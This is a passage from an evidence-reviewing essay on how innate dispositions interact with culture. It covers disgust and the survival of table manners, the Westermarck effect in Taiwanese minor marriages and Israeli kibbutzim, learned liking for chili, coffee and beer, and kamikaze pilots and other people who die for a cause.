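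Long experience seems to weaken the fear of snakes too. Coelho, Polák and colleagues (2021), in *Fear inoculation among snake experts*, surveyed snake handlers, firefighters who remove snakes from houses, and students in Bangkok. On a 12-point scale of snake fear, people who had been bitten averaged 0.6 and everyone else 4.2. Self-selection is a problem, since people terrified of snakes rarely take jobs handling them. The bitten people also had far more experience with snakes, so the bites probably didn't reduce the fear. Coelho and colleagues cite a Nigerian study in which people who met snakes more often feared them less, but people who had been bitten were more likely to kill them.

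### Whether disgust decides which norms last

An innate readiness could also affect whole cultures, if people remember and pass on some rules more easily than others. Nichols (2002), in *On the Genealogy of Norms*, tested this with European table manners. As Morin (2011) describes in *When does psychology drive culture*, Nichols took rules from a sixteenth-century guide to boys' manners by the scholar Erasmus. One group of people used a checklist to judge whether each rule forbade something disgusting, and another group judged whether the rule still applied. Most of the rules against disgusting acts had survived, and most of the others had not.

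Nichols attributes this to people remembering emotional material better, which makes them more likely to enforce and teach a rule whose violation disgusts them. The sociologist Norbert Elias had earlier proposed nearly the opposite, that Europeans gradually became disgusted by more things and their manners changed as a result. There is also a risk of circularity, because the people judging the rules grew up with the ones that survived, which may have taught them what to find disgusting. The checklist reduces this risk but can't remove it. Rules against spreading germs might also have lasted partly because they kept people healthy.

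Even if Nichols is right, the effect may take centuries to appear. Morin argues that innate preferences matter most when a custom has to pass through many people, none of whom can reach more than a few others. Soon after Erasmus's book came out, his fame would probably have mattered more than disgust. Institutions can outweigh innate preferences for longer. Missionaries in the Solomon Islands could teach the difficult doctrine of the Trinity to hundreds of people at a time, with books to preserve it, while the local beliefs about ancestral spirits had to be easy to remember.

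Food taboos raise the same question. The anthropologists Daniel Fessler and Carlos David Navarrete argued in 2003 that more taboos apply to meat than to plants because meat is more likely to carry disease, and people are therefore readier to find it disgusting. Disgust here means revulsion at the idea of eating something, which *Disgust toward meat may be a relic of our evolutionary past* (Dolan, 2025) distinguishes from disliking its taste or smell. The National Humanities Center's *One Man's Meat* (2011) instead attributes the taboos to people's sympathy for animals and guilt about killing them, because forbidding some species helps them feel less responsible for eating the rest. The two explanations start from different innate emotions.

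A moral rule can also cause disgust. Fessler et al. (2003), in *Disgust sensitivity and meat consumption*, surveyed 945 adults to see whether people become vegetarians on moral grounds because they are easily disgusted. Those who were more easily disgusted ate more meat, and moral vegetarians were no more sensitive than people who avoided meat for other reasons. The researchers concluded that moral vegetarians come to find meat disgusting because they think eating it is wrong. A single survey can't show whether the disgust or the moral belief came first, but these results make disgust a poor explanation for why these people gave up meat.

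In Fiji, women avoid certain toxic sea creatures during pregnancy. Henrich and Henrich (2010) studied how they learn these taboos, including the role of respected "wise women". Taste-aversion learning might have helped to start such a taboo, if somebody fell ill after eating one of these animals. But a woman can learn the taboo by copying people she trusts, even if she has never been ill from the food and doesn't find it disgusting. Some women also reported avoiding spices, which suggests that copying can pass on unnecessary rules along with useful ones, as it could when a young Aleut learns to build a kayak.

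## Childhood familiarity against arranged marriage

An innate readiness to learn may also affect whom people find attractive. In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together as small children feel little sexual interest in each other later. He thought this aversion, now called the Westermarck effect, evolved because children of relatives are more likely to be unhealthy, and the people a child grows up with are usually relatives. But on his account the aversion comes from living together, so unrelated children in the same household should develop it too. That would make it a kind of prepared learning, in which early experience determines whom the aversion applies to.

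Sigmund Freud believed nearly the opposite, that a child's first sexual feelings are for its own family and that only the incest taboo stops people from acting on them. *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* (Shor and Simchai, 2009) explains that he took people's disgust at incest as a cover for attraction they had repressed. By 1920 few scholars still thought Westermarck was right.

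Most brothers and sisters grow up together and are also forbidden to marry, so studying them can't show which of the two causes their lack of sexual interest in each other. A better test would use couples who grew up together and whose families then insisted that they marry. Until the mid-twentieth century, a Chinese form of arranged marriage produced many such couples.

### Brides raised by their mothers-in-law

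In *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem*, the anthropologist Arthur Wolf uses the term "major marriage" for marriages in which the bride and groom usually met on their wedding day, as young adults. In minor marriage, the groom's family adopted a girl, often as a baby, and raised her as a "little daughter-in-law". A woman who had a son and then a daughter would commonly give the daughter away and nurse her son's future wife instead. Freud's theory implies that couples in minor marriages should have been attracted to each other, since no taboo stood in the way, while Westermarck's implies that their marriages should have gone badly.

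Wolf could check because Taiwan's Japanese colonial government kept unusually good records. In 1905 the police interviewed every adult on the island, and from then on households had to report each birth, death, marriage and divorce within ten days. Wolf used the registers to reconstruct more than 20,000 marriages. When the family had adopted the bride early, minor marriages had 40% lower fertility than major marriages and were three times as likely to end in divorce. (The gap is smaller if one includes brides adopted at any age. Shor and Simchai report Wolf's overall figure as 25% more children in major marriages, which means 20% fewer in minor ones.)

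Wolf also asked relatives and neighbors about 551 women. By their account, women who had married a childhood companion were more than twice as likely to have affairs as women who had married a stranger. These reports are hearsay, but they suggest that women who married childhood companions hadn't lost interest in sex altogether.

### Births by the age at which the couple met

If growing up together causes the problem, a girl who arrived later should have had a more fertile marriage. To test this, Wolf divided the number of births by the number of years the women were married between the ages of 15 and 45. He also made an index that counts divorces, subtracting five births for each one as a rough estimate of the children the couple would otherwise have had:

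fertility/divorce index = (births − 5 × divorces) ÷ years of marriage

The gap between the two measures therefore shows roughly how many divorces there were. All figures in the table are per 1,000 years of marriage, and the last column is the gap divided by five.

| Wife's age when the couple met | Births | Fertility/divorce index | Implied divorces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 185 | 122 | 12.6 |
| 1 | 197 | 134 | 12.6 |
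| 2 | 210 | 159 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 229 | 167 | 12.4 |
| 5 | 225 | 184 | 8.2 |
| 7 | 253 | 218 | 7.0 |
| 9 | 266 | 248 | 3.6 |

A woman who stayed married for all 30 years would have about five or six children at the lowest of these birth rates and eight at the highest. More than half of the rise comes in the first three years. Wolf concludes that meeting at any age before ten has some effect, and that meeting before age three has an especially strong one. The figures for older girls come from fewer marriages and are more erratic. For example, the implied divorce rate jumps back to 9 for girls who arrived at ten.

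The boy's age mattered much less. Among wives adopted as babies, the birth rate stayed between 179 and 191 whether the boy had been one or seven when the girl arrived. It rose only if he had been at least eight, perhaps because a boy already at school wouldn't have played much with a baby.

The aversion seems to depend on how old the younger partner was when the couple met, whether that was the boy or the girl. The sexologist Havelock Ellis half suspected that only girls develop it. But about 5% of the brides had joined the family before their husbands were born, sometimes because the parents believed that adopting a girl would help them have a son, and the birth rate in these couples was still only 193. Wolf gives 180 for the matching couples in which the girl was the baby, although his table works out nearer 185. When the boy was younger, the girl's age made no clear difference.

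### Ill-treatment, poor health and shame

Critics have proposed several other reasons why minor marriages failed. According to *Incest/Inbreeding Taboos*, an encyclopedia article skeptical of Westermarck, these marriages were for the poor, had low status and attracted public ridicule, and the families often mistreated the girls. A bad diet or illness in childhood could also have left a woman less able to have children.

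Low status can't explain the pattern in the table, because every couple in it had a minor marriage. Ill-treatment might, since a girl who arrived as a baby had more years of it than one who arrived at nine. The best check is to look at women who were raised as little daughters-in-law but married someone else, for instance because the boy had died. They had the same kind of childhood, but their husbands were strangers. Wolf found in earlier work that these women had about as many children as other women in major marriages. Some may have avoided the original match because they were healthier or more determined, but that is less likely for those whose intended husband died.

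A girl might also have resented the boy in particular, because his parents favored him. But parents presumably favored a son eight years older at least as much, and marriages to such sons produced more children.

The anthropologist Dwight Read objects instead that the children grew up as brother and sister and learned otherwise only around the time of the wedding, so the marriage required them to break the incest taboo. But a boy who was six or seven when the baby girl arrived would surely remember that she came from another family, and his marriage was no more fertile than that of a boy who had been one year old. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2003) provide more direct evidence on kinship beliefs in *Does morality have a biological basis?* They found that the longer people had lived with a sibling of the opposite sex, the more strongly they opposed incest, even when the two weren't genetically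 related. Believing that the sibling was a relative made no difference once the researchers accounted for the years lived together. However, the study measured moral opinions, not attraction.

Shor and Simchai also describe Justine McCabe's study of a Lebanese village, which didn't involve adoption. Some men there had married their father's brother's daughter, often after growing up with her almost as a sister. These couples had 23% fewer children than other couples and were four times as likely to divorce. Genetic problems from cousin marriage may account for some of the difference in births, but they are unlikely to explain the divorces.

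The Westermarck effect therefore explains the Taiwanese figures better than rival explanations do. But Shor and Simchai are right that "aversion" may be too strong a word for couples who typically had more than four children. It is hard to tell from the births alone, because the husband's parents wanted grandsons and had a lot of power over the couple, so some couples may have had children out of duty.

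### What the child responds to

Wolf found that when the wife was the younger partner, only her age at meeting affected the outcome, as if the aversion were mostly hers. But he doubts that wives in these families had enough power to refuse their husbands or obtain a divorce alone. The husbands must have felt it too, so it puzzled him that their own ages made little difference.

One of the three explanations he considers draws on the psychologist Eleanor Maccoby's observation that children start drifting into same-sex groups in their third year. The younger child joins such a group later, so that child's age would determine how long the couple played together.

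The anthropologist Hill Gates suggested that babies nursed by the same woman grow up to smell alike, and that people avoid partners who smell like relatives. This would explain why the first two years mattered so much. It would also explain why the boy's age didn't matter, since he had drunk the same woman's milk however old he was. It wouldn't explain why girls who arrived at five or six, long after weaning, were also affected.

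Wolf prefers a third explanation, based on the psychiatrist John Bowlby's work on attachment. Babies cling to someone older and stronger, and the older person responds by caring for them. In Wolf's view, attachment and care evolved together with incest avoidance and are incompatible with sexual desire. Whether a couple formed this bond would depend on the younger partner's age.

A researcher could test these ideas by working out which women were probably nursing when they adopted a girl. The registers make this possible because they record when babies died or left for another family, but Wolf warns that it would be a huge job.

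### Marriages between children of the kibbutz

The other famous evidence comes from the kibbutzim, Israel's collective farming communities. Until about the 1980s, most of them raised children from birth in same-age groups, typically of around 15. The children ate, bathed and slept in a shared house and visited their parents for a few hours each afternoon. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people who had grown up this way and found only 14 between members of the same group. None of those 14 couples had spent all of their first six years together. He also found no sexual activity between adolescents from the same group in one kibbutz he studied closely, according to an abstract in PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance*, part of an online catalog of proposed evolutionary adaptations.

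Whether 14 is a small number depends on how many such marriages would have happened anyway. Shepher thought about 4% of marriages should fall within small groups, which would be roughly 110 couples. As a simple model, suppose people choose a spouse at random from everyone they might plausibly marry:

expected share = opposite-sex members of the group ÷ all plausible partners

If a group had six opposite-sex members, an expected share of 4% means each person had only 150 plausible partners. But almost everyone left for the army after school and met many more people there. With 1,200 plausible partners, the expected share falls to 0.5%, or 14 couples.

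John Hartung reanalyzed Shepher's data in 1985 and found no shortage of these marriages. Shor (2015), in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, describes the rate he found as close to expected, while *Incest/Inbreeding Taboos* describes it as higher than expected. In either case, the total of 14 marriages is poor evidence for an aversion.

All 14 couples had spent part of their first six years apart, which is more telling. If half of the possible pairs had been together for all six years, the chance that none of the 14 couples came from that half would be (1/2)<sup>14</sup>, or about 1 in 16,000. Most groups were stable, so the true share was probably higher than half. However, Shepher chose the six-year cutoff after seeing his results, and a longer cutoff makes it more likely that every couple falls short.

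### What kibbutz children felt

Marriage records don't show who people were attracted to, so Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 adults who had lived in these groups from birth until at least age six. A third recalled strong attraction to at least one member of their group, and another 20% recalled moderate attraction. Most of the rest were indifferent, and only two, both women, described an aversion. Men were much more likely to report attraction (24 of 32, compared with 8 of 28 women). Only three people reported having consensual intercourse with someone from their group.

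This is strong evidence against the idea that growing up together always prevents attraction. It is weaker evidence that growing up together has no effect, because Shor and Simchai had no comparison group. The interviewees had about six opposite-sex peers each. If every peer had the same independent chance of attracting them, a chance of only 12% would be enough for half of the interviewees to be attracted to somebody:

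1 − (1 − 0.12)<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.54

Nobody knows what the figure would be for ordinary classmates, but it could well be higher. Some interviewees made the comparison themselves. A 24-year-old man had been a little less attracted to girls in his group than to other girls, while a 34-year-old had noticed no difference.

Other critics argued that the younger interviewees had spent more time with their parents than earlier generations, so they hadn't had a true kibbutz childhood. Shor and Simchai (2012), in *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim*, replied that everyone in the sample had slept, eaten and washed with the group until at least age six. They also accepted that growing up together probably affects attraction somewhat, perhaps because people get used to each other.

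Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel surveyed 49 people raised on kibbutzim and came to a different conclusion. They asked respondents to rate how they would feel about kissing or having sex with each opposite-sex member of their old group, on a scale from −10 to 10. Men's average scores in the two samples were −2.05 and −1.39, and the longer a man had lived with a woman, the less the idea appealed to him. Among women, longer shared childhoods went with more attraction. Westermarck's theory doesn't predict the result for women, which also conflicts with Wolf's finding that both sexes were equally affected in Taiwan. Neither the men's nor the women's result is secure, because the survey had so few respondents.

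Shor argues that the two kibbutz studies disagree less than they seem to. He and Simchai counted people as attracted if they had ever been attracted to even one peer, usually in adolescence. Lieberman and Lobel combined each person's present feelings about everyone in the group, often years after the group had broken up. If a man rates one woman at 8 and five others at −3, his average is about −1.2, so Shor and Simchai would count him as attracted and Lieberman and Lobel would count him as mildly averse.

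Lieberman and Lobel's respondents also judged sex between a brother and sister far more harshly than sex between two kibbutz classmates. The averages were 3.8 and 8.9 on a scale from 1 (most wrong) to 10 (least wrong). Yet kibbutz children had spent more time with their classmates than with their siblings. Lieberman and Lobel suspect that people exaggerated their disgust at sibling incest to seem normal. Shor attributes the gap to the power of the incest taboo, which is the simpler explanation, although he allows that siblings might also recognize each other by smell.

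### Did the kibbutz approve?

Shepher believed that parents and other kibbutz members favored marriages within the group, and concluded that only an aversion could explain why there were so few. Shor and Simchai found that he had little evidence of this approval beyond one parent's joke about a boy found in a girl's bed. Several earlier researchers had reported disapproval of sex between group members, and one, Albert Rabin, compared it to the taboo on sex between brothers and sisters. Attitudes varied between kibbutzim and relaxed after the 1960s, but many of Shor and Simchai's interviewees remembered hearing similar disapproval. One woman, who dated a former classmate when both were in their mid-twenties, heard people ask whether it was incest. Another became involved with a classmate only after both had left the army and were in New York, and they kept the relationship secret.

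Half of the interviewees also said they hadn't wanted to damage the group. The odds of reporting attraction were about 80 to 110 times higher in loosely knit groups than in close ones, but estimates that large are unreliable with only 60 people. Members of close groups may also have had more contact as children, in which case Westermarck would predict the same difference.

On most kibbutzim, both the norm and the supposed aversion discouraged marriage between people raised together, so we can't tell from the low number of such marriages which of them kept people apart. Minor marriage is the better test because custom there favored marriage between people raised together.

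### Brothers and sisters

Evidence from actual siblings also suggests that growing up together reduces sexual interest without eliminating it. Babchishin, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest*, surveyed 1,863 adults online, mainly in North America and Germany. About 13% reported some sexual contact with a sibling. It typically began around age ten, and the researchers classified about half the cases as coercive. Contact was more common between half-siblings and step-siblings than between full siblings.

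People who had lived more closely with a sibling in childhood were less likely to report sexual contact with that sibling. This link disappeared when the researchers controlled for many other factors, including sexual interest in the sibling and disgust at incest. The Westermarck effect is supposed to work by changing those feelings, so controlling for them would hide it even if it were real. A separate analysis found a small indirect link, in which people who had lived more closely with a sibling tended to have less sexual interest in them, and people with less interest tended to report less incest. The participants were volunteers recalling their childhoods, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

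### The verdict on minor marriage, by outcome

Custom determined whether the couple married. When Wolf began fieldwork in northern Taiwan in the late 1950s, nearly half of the women over thirty had entered minor marriages. *Incest/Inbreeding Taboos* reports that in Roman Egypt, 15 to 21% of recorded marriages were between full brothers and sisters, and that most of these produced children. But parents arranged minor marriages, so such a wedding shows little about what either spouse wanted.

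Couples who had grown up together had fewer births, more divorces and more reported affairs. Wolf had to infer their aversion from these outcomes because people were too reticent about sex for direct interviews. The outcomes suggest that social pressure could get a couple to marry and usually to have children, but often couldn't make them attracted to each other.

In these marriages, an innate disposition probably lowered genetic fitness. If the Westermarck effect evolved to prevent inbreeding, it did nothing useful for these couples, who weren't related. Growing up together is normally a good sign of kinship, but adopting the bride made it misleading.

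### When the young could refuse

Parents could impose a minor marriage only while their children depended on them. Between the two world wars, more young people in northern Taiwan found ways to earn a living outside the family. Many then refused to marry the person they had grown up with, and minor marriages became rarer while parents went on arranging major ones. On the mainland, the 1950 Marriage Law banned child betrothal. *Visions of Marriage*, a study of several generations on the Taiwan-governed Kinmen islands, describes a broader shift away from treating marriage mainly as a way to continue the male family line.

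Arranged marriages to strangers lasted longer, so the young weren't simply rejecting their parents' right to choose. But they may have refused minor marriage because it was ridiculed, which makes their refusals weaker evidence of an aversion than the birth records.

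## Learning to like chili, coffee and other aversive tastes

In minor marriage and the Ramadan fast, social pressure changed what people did more than what they felt. With chili, the feeling itself often changes, and people come to enjoy a burn they disliked as small children. Psychologists call this hedonic reversal.

### The aversion people start with

Newborns make a face at bitter tastes, even if they were born without a cerebrum, the part of the brain that controls voluntary movement. Forestell and Mennella (2017), in *The Relationship Between Infant Facial Expressions and Food Acceptance*, report that these babies react much as other newborns do, so the response must come from lower in the brain. Refusing to swallow develops slightly later. Newborns drink a weak sugar solution just as readily when it contains a bitter chemical, and only begin to reject the bitter version at about two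 weeks.

The burn of chili is a kind of pain, not a taste, and people don't have to learn to feel it. *Chili pepper preference development and its impact on dietary intake* (Siebert, Lee and Prescott, 2022) explains that the chemical capsaicin activates TRPV1, a receptor on nerve endings that also detects heat. This is why chili feels hot at any temperature.

### Chili in a Mexican village

The psychologist Paul Rozin spent a month in a village of about 1,500 people near Oaxaca, in southern Mexico. He told NPR that everyone there over four or five loved hot chili. Nearly every savory dish contained chili, and children ate what their families ate.

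*The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans* (Rozin and Schiller, 1980) draws on interviews and tests with 395 people in Mexico and the United States. It concludes that eating food with gradually increasing amounts of chili seems to be enough to make people like chili. Among Mexicans aged 5 to 16, the older ones could generally tolerate more chili.

They also gave chili eaters increasingly hot crackers to rate. Many people's favorite was just below the level they found unpleasant or refused to try. This is odd, because liking for most things tapers off gradually as they get stronger.

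### Whether the burn just gets weaker

Chili eaters might simply lose sensitivity until a hot dish stops hurting, and frequent eaters do report less burn. In a study of 32 people that Siebert and colleagues summarize, those who liked chili rated the burn of capsaicin 5.8 on average, while those who didn't eat it rated it 15.0. However, people who feel less burn to begin with may be more willing to eat chili.

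In *Inducible desensitization to capsaicin with repeated low-dose exposure in human volunteers*, Nolden, Lenart and colleagues (2024) dealt with this problem by randomly assigning people to groups. For two weeks, 31 adults rinsed their mouths twice a day with weak capsaicin and 20 others used a bitter rinse. Only the capsaicin group's burn ratings fell significantly. In a second study of 45 people, the burn fell by about 20%. So Rozin was probably wrong to tell NPR that the signal reaching the brain stays the same. It isn't clear what changes, though, because the activity of the gene for the TRPV1 receptor didn't fall.

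But Rozin's main claim, that loss of sensitivity isn't enough to explain the liking, still looks right. A 20% reduction makes a burn of 10 feel like an 8, which is still a burn. Even someone who could no longer feel the burn at all would only become indifferent to chili, whereas many chili lovers want a burn close to the worst they can stand. In a British trial, 12 people ate a spicy meal once a week for five weeks and came to find it more pleasant. Higher burn ratings tended to go with more liking, the opposite of what we would expect if loss of sensitivity explained the liking. A weaker burn may still make it easier for beginners to keep eating chili.

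### Exposure, good food and company

Repeated exposure makes babies more willing to eat many foods, usually after eight to ten tastes. It may also change how they experience the taste. Babies who can't digest ordinary formula often drink one that tastes bitter and sour. When researchers gave bitter cereal to babies aged four to nine months, 38% of the breastfed babies and 25% of those on ordinary formula gaped, but none of those on the bitter formula did.

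Another experiment that Forestell and Mennella describe shows that eating more of a food doesn't always mean liking it more. One group of babies ate green beans every day for eight days. A second group ate green beans followed by peaches. Both groups came to eat more beans, but only the babies who also had peaches made fewer faces of distaste. Pairing the beans with a food the babies enjoyed seems to have changed how they felt about the beans faster than exposure alone.

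People usually eat chili with food they enjoy. In *Chili pepper and reversal of innate aversions*, Rozin reports that 54% of American college students ate it on pizza and 47% with meat or fish, but only 4% with sweets. In an experiment with 40 people, he and his colleagues found that the burn made a cracker more pleasant while the cracker's flavor lasted. People who liked chili slightly showed this effect only with a weak burn, while those who liked it more also enjoyed stronger burns.

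Other people's example also affects what we eat. *Mere social knowledge impacts children's consumption and categorization of foods* (DeJesus, 2017) cites a study in which four-year-olds were more likely to try a new food when another child ate it than when a teacher did. But a child might choose a food to show that they know what other children like, without enjoying it any more. Rats provide stronger evidence that liking itself can change, because their preferences lasted. In *Enduring social enhancement of rats' preferences for the palatable and the piquant*, Galef let rats spend eight half-hour sessions with another rat that had just eaten one of two equally palatable diets. The rats that had this contact preferred that diet for more than a month, and exposure to the diet alone wasn't enough to produce this effect.

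### Dogs, pigs and chimpanzees

The dogs and pigs in the village Rozin studied ate chili every day because they lived on leftovers. He offered a few of them a choice between a cheese cracker and a cracker with hot sauce, and couldn't find one that preferred the hot sauce. These animals had eaten chili in their food for years, so repeated exposure and pairing with food aren't enough to make dogs and pigs like it. Rozin and two colleagues had also tried to give laboratory rats a taste for chili, and largely failed.

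There are a few exceptions. Rozin and Keith Kennel reported in 1983 that some American pets had come to like spicy food. They also studied two chimpanzees at the University of Pennsylvania, whose caretaker offered them increasingly spicy crackers. According to Improbable Research's *Some chimps like it [spiced crackers] hot* (2010), the chimpanzees gradually came to prefer the spicy crackers to plain ones. The preference lasted for months and extended to a different kind of spicy cracker.

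Rozin thinks that liking chili depends on understanding that the burn is harmless, which would explain why so few animals like it. But the exceptions, pets and captive chimpanzees, fit a social explanation at least as well, because they get food from people they know, unlike a pig eating garbage. The village comparison between children and animals is also uneven, since parents can start a child on small amounts, while the dogs and pigs got whatever the adults had left. Comparing pets and strays on the same gradually hotter diet would be more informative.

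### Enjoying a harmless threat

Rozin calls his explanation benign masochism. Chili sets off an innate warning, and the body responds with sweat and tears as if it were in danger. The eater knows there is no danger and enjoys the mismatch, much as people enjoy being frightened on a roller coaster. This would explain why so many people like a burn close to their limit.

Rozin, Guillot and colleagues (2013), in *Glad to be sad, and other examples of benign masochism*, asked 243 American students and 147 people recruited online to rate how much they liked 29 things that are usually unpleasant at first. The scale ran from 0 (not at all) to 100 (as much as anything). The table gives the percentage who rated each item above 50.

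| Item | Students | Online sample |
|---|---|---|
| Spicy food | 65 | 64 |
| The burn in the mouth | 43 | 42 |
| Sweating from spicy food | 24 | 25 |
| Thrill rides | 74 | 55 |
| Sad music | 61 | 50 |
| Beer | 51 | 41 |
| Unsweetened coffee | 31 | 26 |
| Bitter foods in general | 23 | 16 |

Many more people liked spicy food than liked the burn, so at least a fifth of each sample must have enjoyed spicy food without much enjoying the burn. Perhaps they put up with the burn for the flavor, in which case their feelings about it may not have reversed.

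The researchers also asked 66 of the online participants whether their favorite level of burn was about the highest they could stand. Of those who answered, 43% said it was, rising to 67% among people who clearly liked the burn. The figures were 59% and 82% for roller coasters, but only 24% and 29% for painful massages. Benign masochism seems to describe many but not all chili lovers.

A four-year-old in Oaxaca is very unlikely to reflect on the difference between real and apparent danger. The theory is more plausible if a child can learn that the burn is safe by repeatedly eating chili without harm, with no conscious reasoning.

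A rival explanation is that the pleasure comes from relief. Next Big Idea Club's *A Psychologist on Why We Love Sad Songs and Spicy Foods* describes an experiment in which people normally found moderate heat painful, but called it pleasurable when they had been warned to expect something much hotter. On this view, people enjoy hot curry because of the cold beer that follows. Rozin and colleagues object that people enjoy the burn while it is happening. Relief might still add to the pleasure.

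Personality seems to play only a small part. Among the students, enjoyment of the burn correlated at only 0.22 with a taste for thrills and new experiences, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Uçuk and Spence (2026), in *Spicy Personality*, give personality more weight, but they also note that Mexicans eat chili largely because it is part of their food tradition. Personality can't explain differences in liking within a village where everyone likes chili.

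Rozin says he doesn't know how the reversal happens. The most likely explanation combines several of these processes. Children encounter chili at family meals, where good food and company make the experience pleasant, and the burn does no harm that would put them off.

### Coffee, beer and inherited differences in taste

Coffee and beer are harder cases because each contains a drug, caffeine or alcohol, that could reward the drinker even if the taste stayed unpleasant. Rozin found beer too bitter at first, kept drinking it and now likes it, but he says he doesn't know what happened.

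Drinking coffee also doesn't show that a person likes bitterness, since milk and sugar hide much of it. Fewer than a third of respondents in the 2013 survey clearly liked unsweetened coffee, and 29% of the students and 44% of the online sample rated it zero.

People also differ in how much bitterness they taste. Researchers often test this with PROP, a chemical that is bitter to some people and nearly tasteless to others. They use the result as a rough guide to how sensitive someone is to the bitterness of coffee, alcohol and vegetables such as broccoli. A gene for a bitter receptor, TAS2R38, explains part of the difference, and people who can't taste PROP have fewer bitter taste receptors. According to *Early Eating Behaviours and Food Acceptance Revisited*, the most sensitive people, known as supertasters, find bitter foods especially hard to accept. So someone who enjoys black coffee may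 have had only a weak aversion to overcome.

Genes also affect how hot people like their food. In an American study of 144 twins, preferred spiciness correlated at 0.44 between identical twins and roughly zero between fraternal twins. A Finnish twin study attributed 18% to 58% of the variation in how much people like the burn of spicy food to genes. But these figures describe differences between people within one country, so they can't explain why chili is much more popular in Mexico than in Finland.

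### What the experience overrides

People who learn to love chili eat it despite an innate aversion to the pain it causes. Some also come to enjoy the burn, so for them, at least, the aversion no longer determines how the pain feels.

Once people have come to like a food they used to dislike, nobody has to make them eat it. Some Mexican villagers say that they crave chili if they go without it for too long. They first ate chili because of their culture, but the experience of eating it changed what they enjoyed, so they are not obeying a norm against their inclinations.

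The receptor still responds to capsaicin after people learn to like chili, and each new generation of children has to learn to like it again. The amounts in food are mostly harmless, so the innate warning is a false alarm, and ignoring it does little harm to health or genetic fitness.

Some unpleasant feelings never seem to become enjoyable. Rozin and colleagues know of nobody who enjoys nausea, and suspect the same is true of any pain from the internal organs. They suggest these feelings are usually signs of a real problem, so it is hard to feel sure they are harmless. This fits the experiments in which illness made rats avoid a taste, since people would have a good reason to stop eating a food that regularly caused nausea. But Rozin and colleagues have also never heard of anyone enjoying boredom, which is safe, so harmlessness alone can't be enough to make an unpleasant feeling enjoyable.

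## Dying for a group or a cause

People can learn to like chili by eating it many times without harm. Some people act against their fear of death and die for a group, though they can have no similar experience of death being safe. A norm might override the drive to survive by itself, or it might do so by drawing on other innate motives, such as love of family and dread of shame.

Japan's kamikaze pilots are the main case here because roughly 3,800 of them died and some left detailed diaries. In October 1944, with an American invasion approaching, Vice Admiral Ōnishi Takijirō set up the Special Attack Force, whose craft could not return to base.

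### How Japan selected the pilots

The anthropologist Emiko Ohnuki-Tierney estimates in *Kamikaze Diaries* (2006) that there were about 4,000 kamikaze pilots. About 3,000 were "boy pilots" from a program for very young recruits. The other 1,000 were university students whom the government had graduated early to draft them.

Officially they were all volunteers, but officers usually gathered a whole corps in a hall, lectured the men on patriotism and told them to step forward if they were willing. Sometimes the officers told the unwilling to step forward instead. Some officers blindfolded the men and asked for raised hands, supposedly to reduce peer pressure, but everyone could hear the uniforms rustle as hands went up.

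A man who refused to volunteer might be sent to the southern front, where he could expect to die anyway. Kuroda Kenjirō refused, but found his name on the list because his superior had reported that the whole corps had volunteered. Soldiers also feared that the state would punish their relatives for any disobedience. One pilot's own side shot him after he returned for the ninth time without having found a target.

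These deaths therefore fail the coercion check used for the Ramadan fast. They also overstate how much chance of survival the pilots gave up:

loss from volunteering = chance of surviving after refusing − chance of surviving after volunteering

Suppose a pilot was sure to die if he volunteered. Volunteering then lowered his chance of survival, as he saw it, by 80 percentage points if he thought refusing gave him an 80% chance of living through the war, but by only 10 points if he thought it gave him a 10% chance. Many student pilots expected to die whatever they did, and some of them reasoned that they might as well die as heroes.

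According to Ohnuki-Tierney, no officer from the military academies volunteered to fly when the kamikaze operation began. The men with the most freedom to stay out seem to have done so, even though, as career officers, they had presumably heard more about dying for the emperor than any drafted student. But she adds that they thought the missions were pointless, so their reluctance may not have been only fear.

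### What the pilots wrote

The state told soldiers that those who died in battle would become gods at the Yasukuni Shrine in Tokyo. David reports in *The Divine Wind* that the pilots typically said farewell by promising to meet there. The student diaries that Ohnuki-Tierney studied show much less faith. Almost all the students became less patriotic on the base, where superiors beat them for trivial offenses. One of them, Hayashi Ichizō, could not honestly say he wished to die for the emperor, but wrote that "it is decided for me that I die for the emperor."

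In May 1945, a third of the men in one army unit said on a psychological questionnaire that they were still undecided about the mission. A man who cleaned and cooked for navy pilots remembered drinking, weeping and broken windows on their last night. Ohnuki-Tierney concludes that the pilots carried out the ideology without believing it.

Force was only part of what moved the pilots. Many wrote that they couldn't bear to protect their own lives while their friends gave theirs. Ichijima Yasuo, a devout Christian, was willing to serve his country and never mentioned the emperor, but he greatly admired the pilots who had died before him.

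These diarists were unusual. Ohnuki-Tierney chose them partly because many were liberals or radicals, the students least likely to volunteer. Christianity Today's *Divine Wind* (2008) points out that only three of the seven in her book were kamikaze pilots. The boy pilots, who made up most of the force, left almost no diaries.

A larger sample gives a different impression. John Orbell and Tomonori Morikawa analyzed letters, poems, wills and memoirs by 661 pilots for *An Evolutionary Account of Suicide Attacks* (2011). According to Whitehouse's *Dying for the group* (2018), these pilots wrote far more about dying for the nation or the emperor than about helping close relatives. But people write wills and farewell letters for others to read, and in a police state a pilot had good reason to write what the authorities wanted. The letters are probably better evidence of what a pilot was expected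 to feel than of what he did feel, which the diaries show more reliably for their few authors.

### Martyrs and suicide attackers

Religious martyrs who could have lived by renouncing their faith had a choice that most of the pilots lacked, so their deaths are stronger evidence that a belief outweighed the drive to survive. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, though, because religious communities celebrate their martyrs and tend to forget the people who gave in.

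In 1897 the sociologist Émile Durkheim described "altruistic suicide", in which a group absorbs its members so completely that they stop valuing their own lives. In one of his examples, taken from an old account of Japan, worshippers of Amida Buddha killed themselves in public without being forced to, while onlookers praised their courage.

Modern suicide attackers usually act for an organization. Whitehouse notes that secular groups carried out most suicide attacks until at least 2000, so religious belief can't be necessary. He also cites surveys in which Palestinian Muslims who went to the mosque more often were more likely to support suicide attacks and to say they would die for their religion, while how often they prayed made no difference. Whitehouse takes this to mean that attachment to a group matters more than doctrine. But people also learn doctrine at mosques, so attendance doesn't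 separate the two very well.

### Feeling at one with a group

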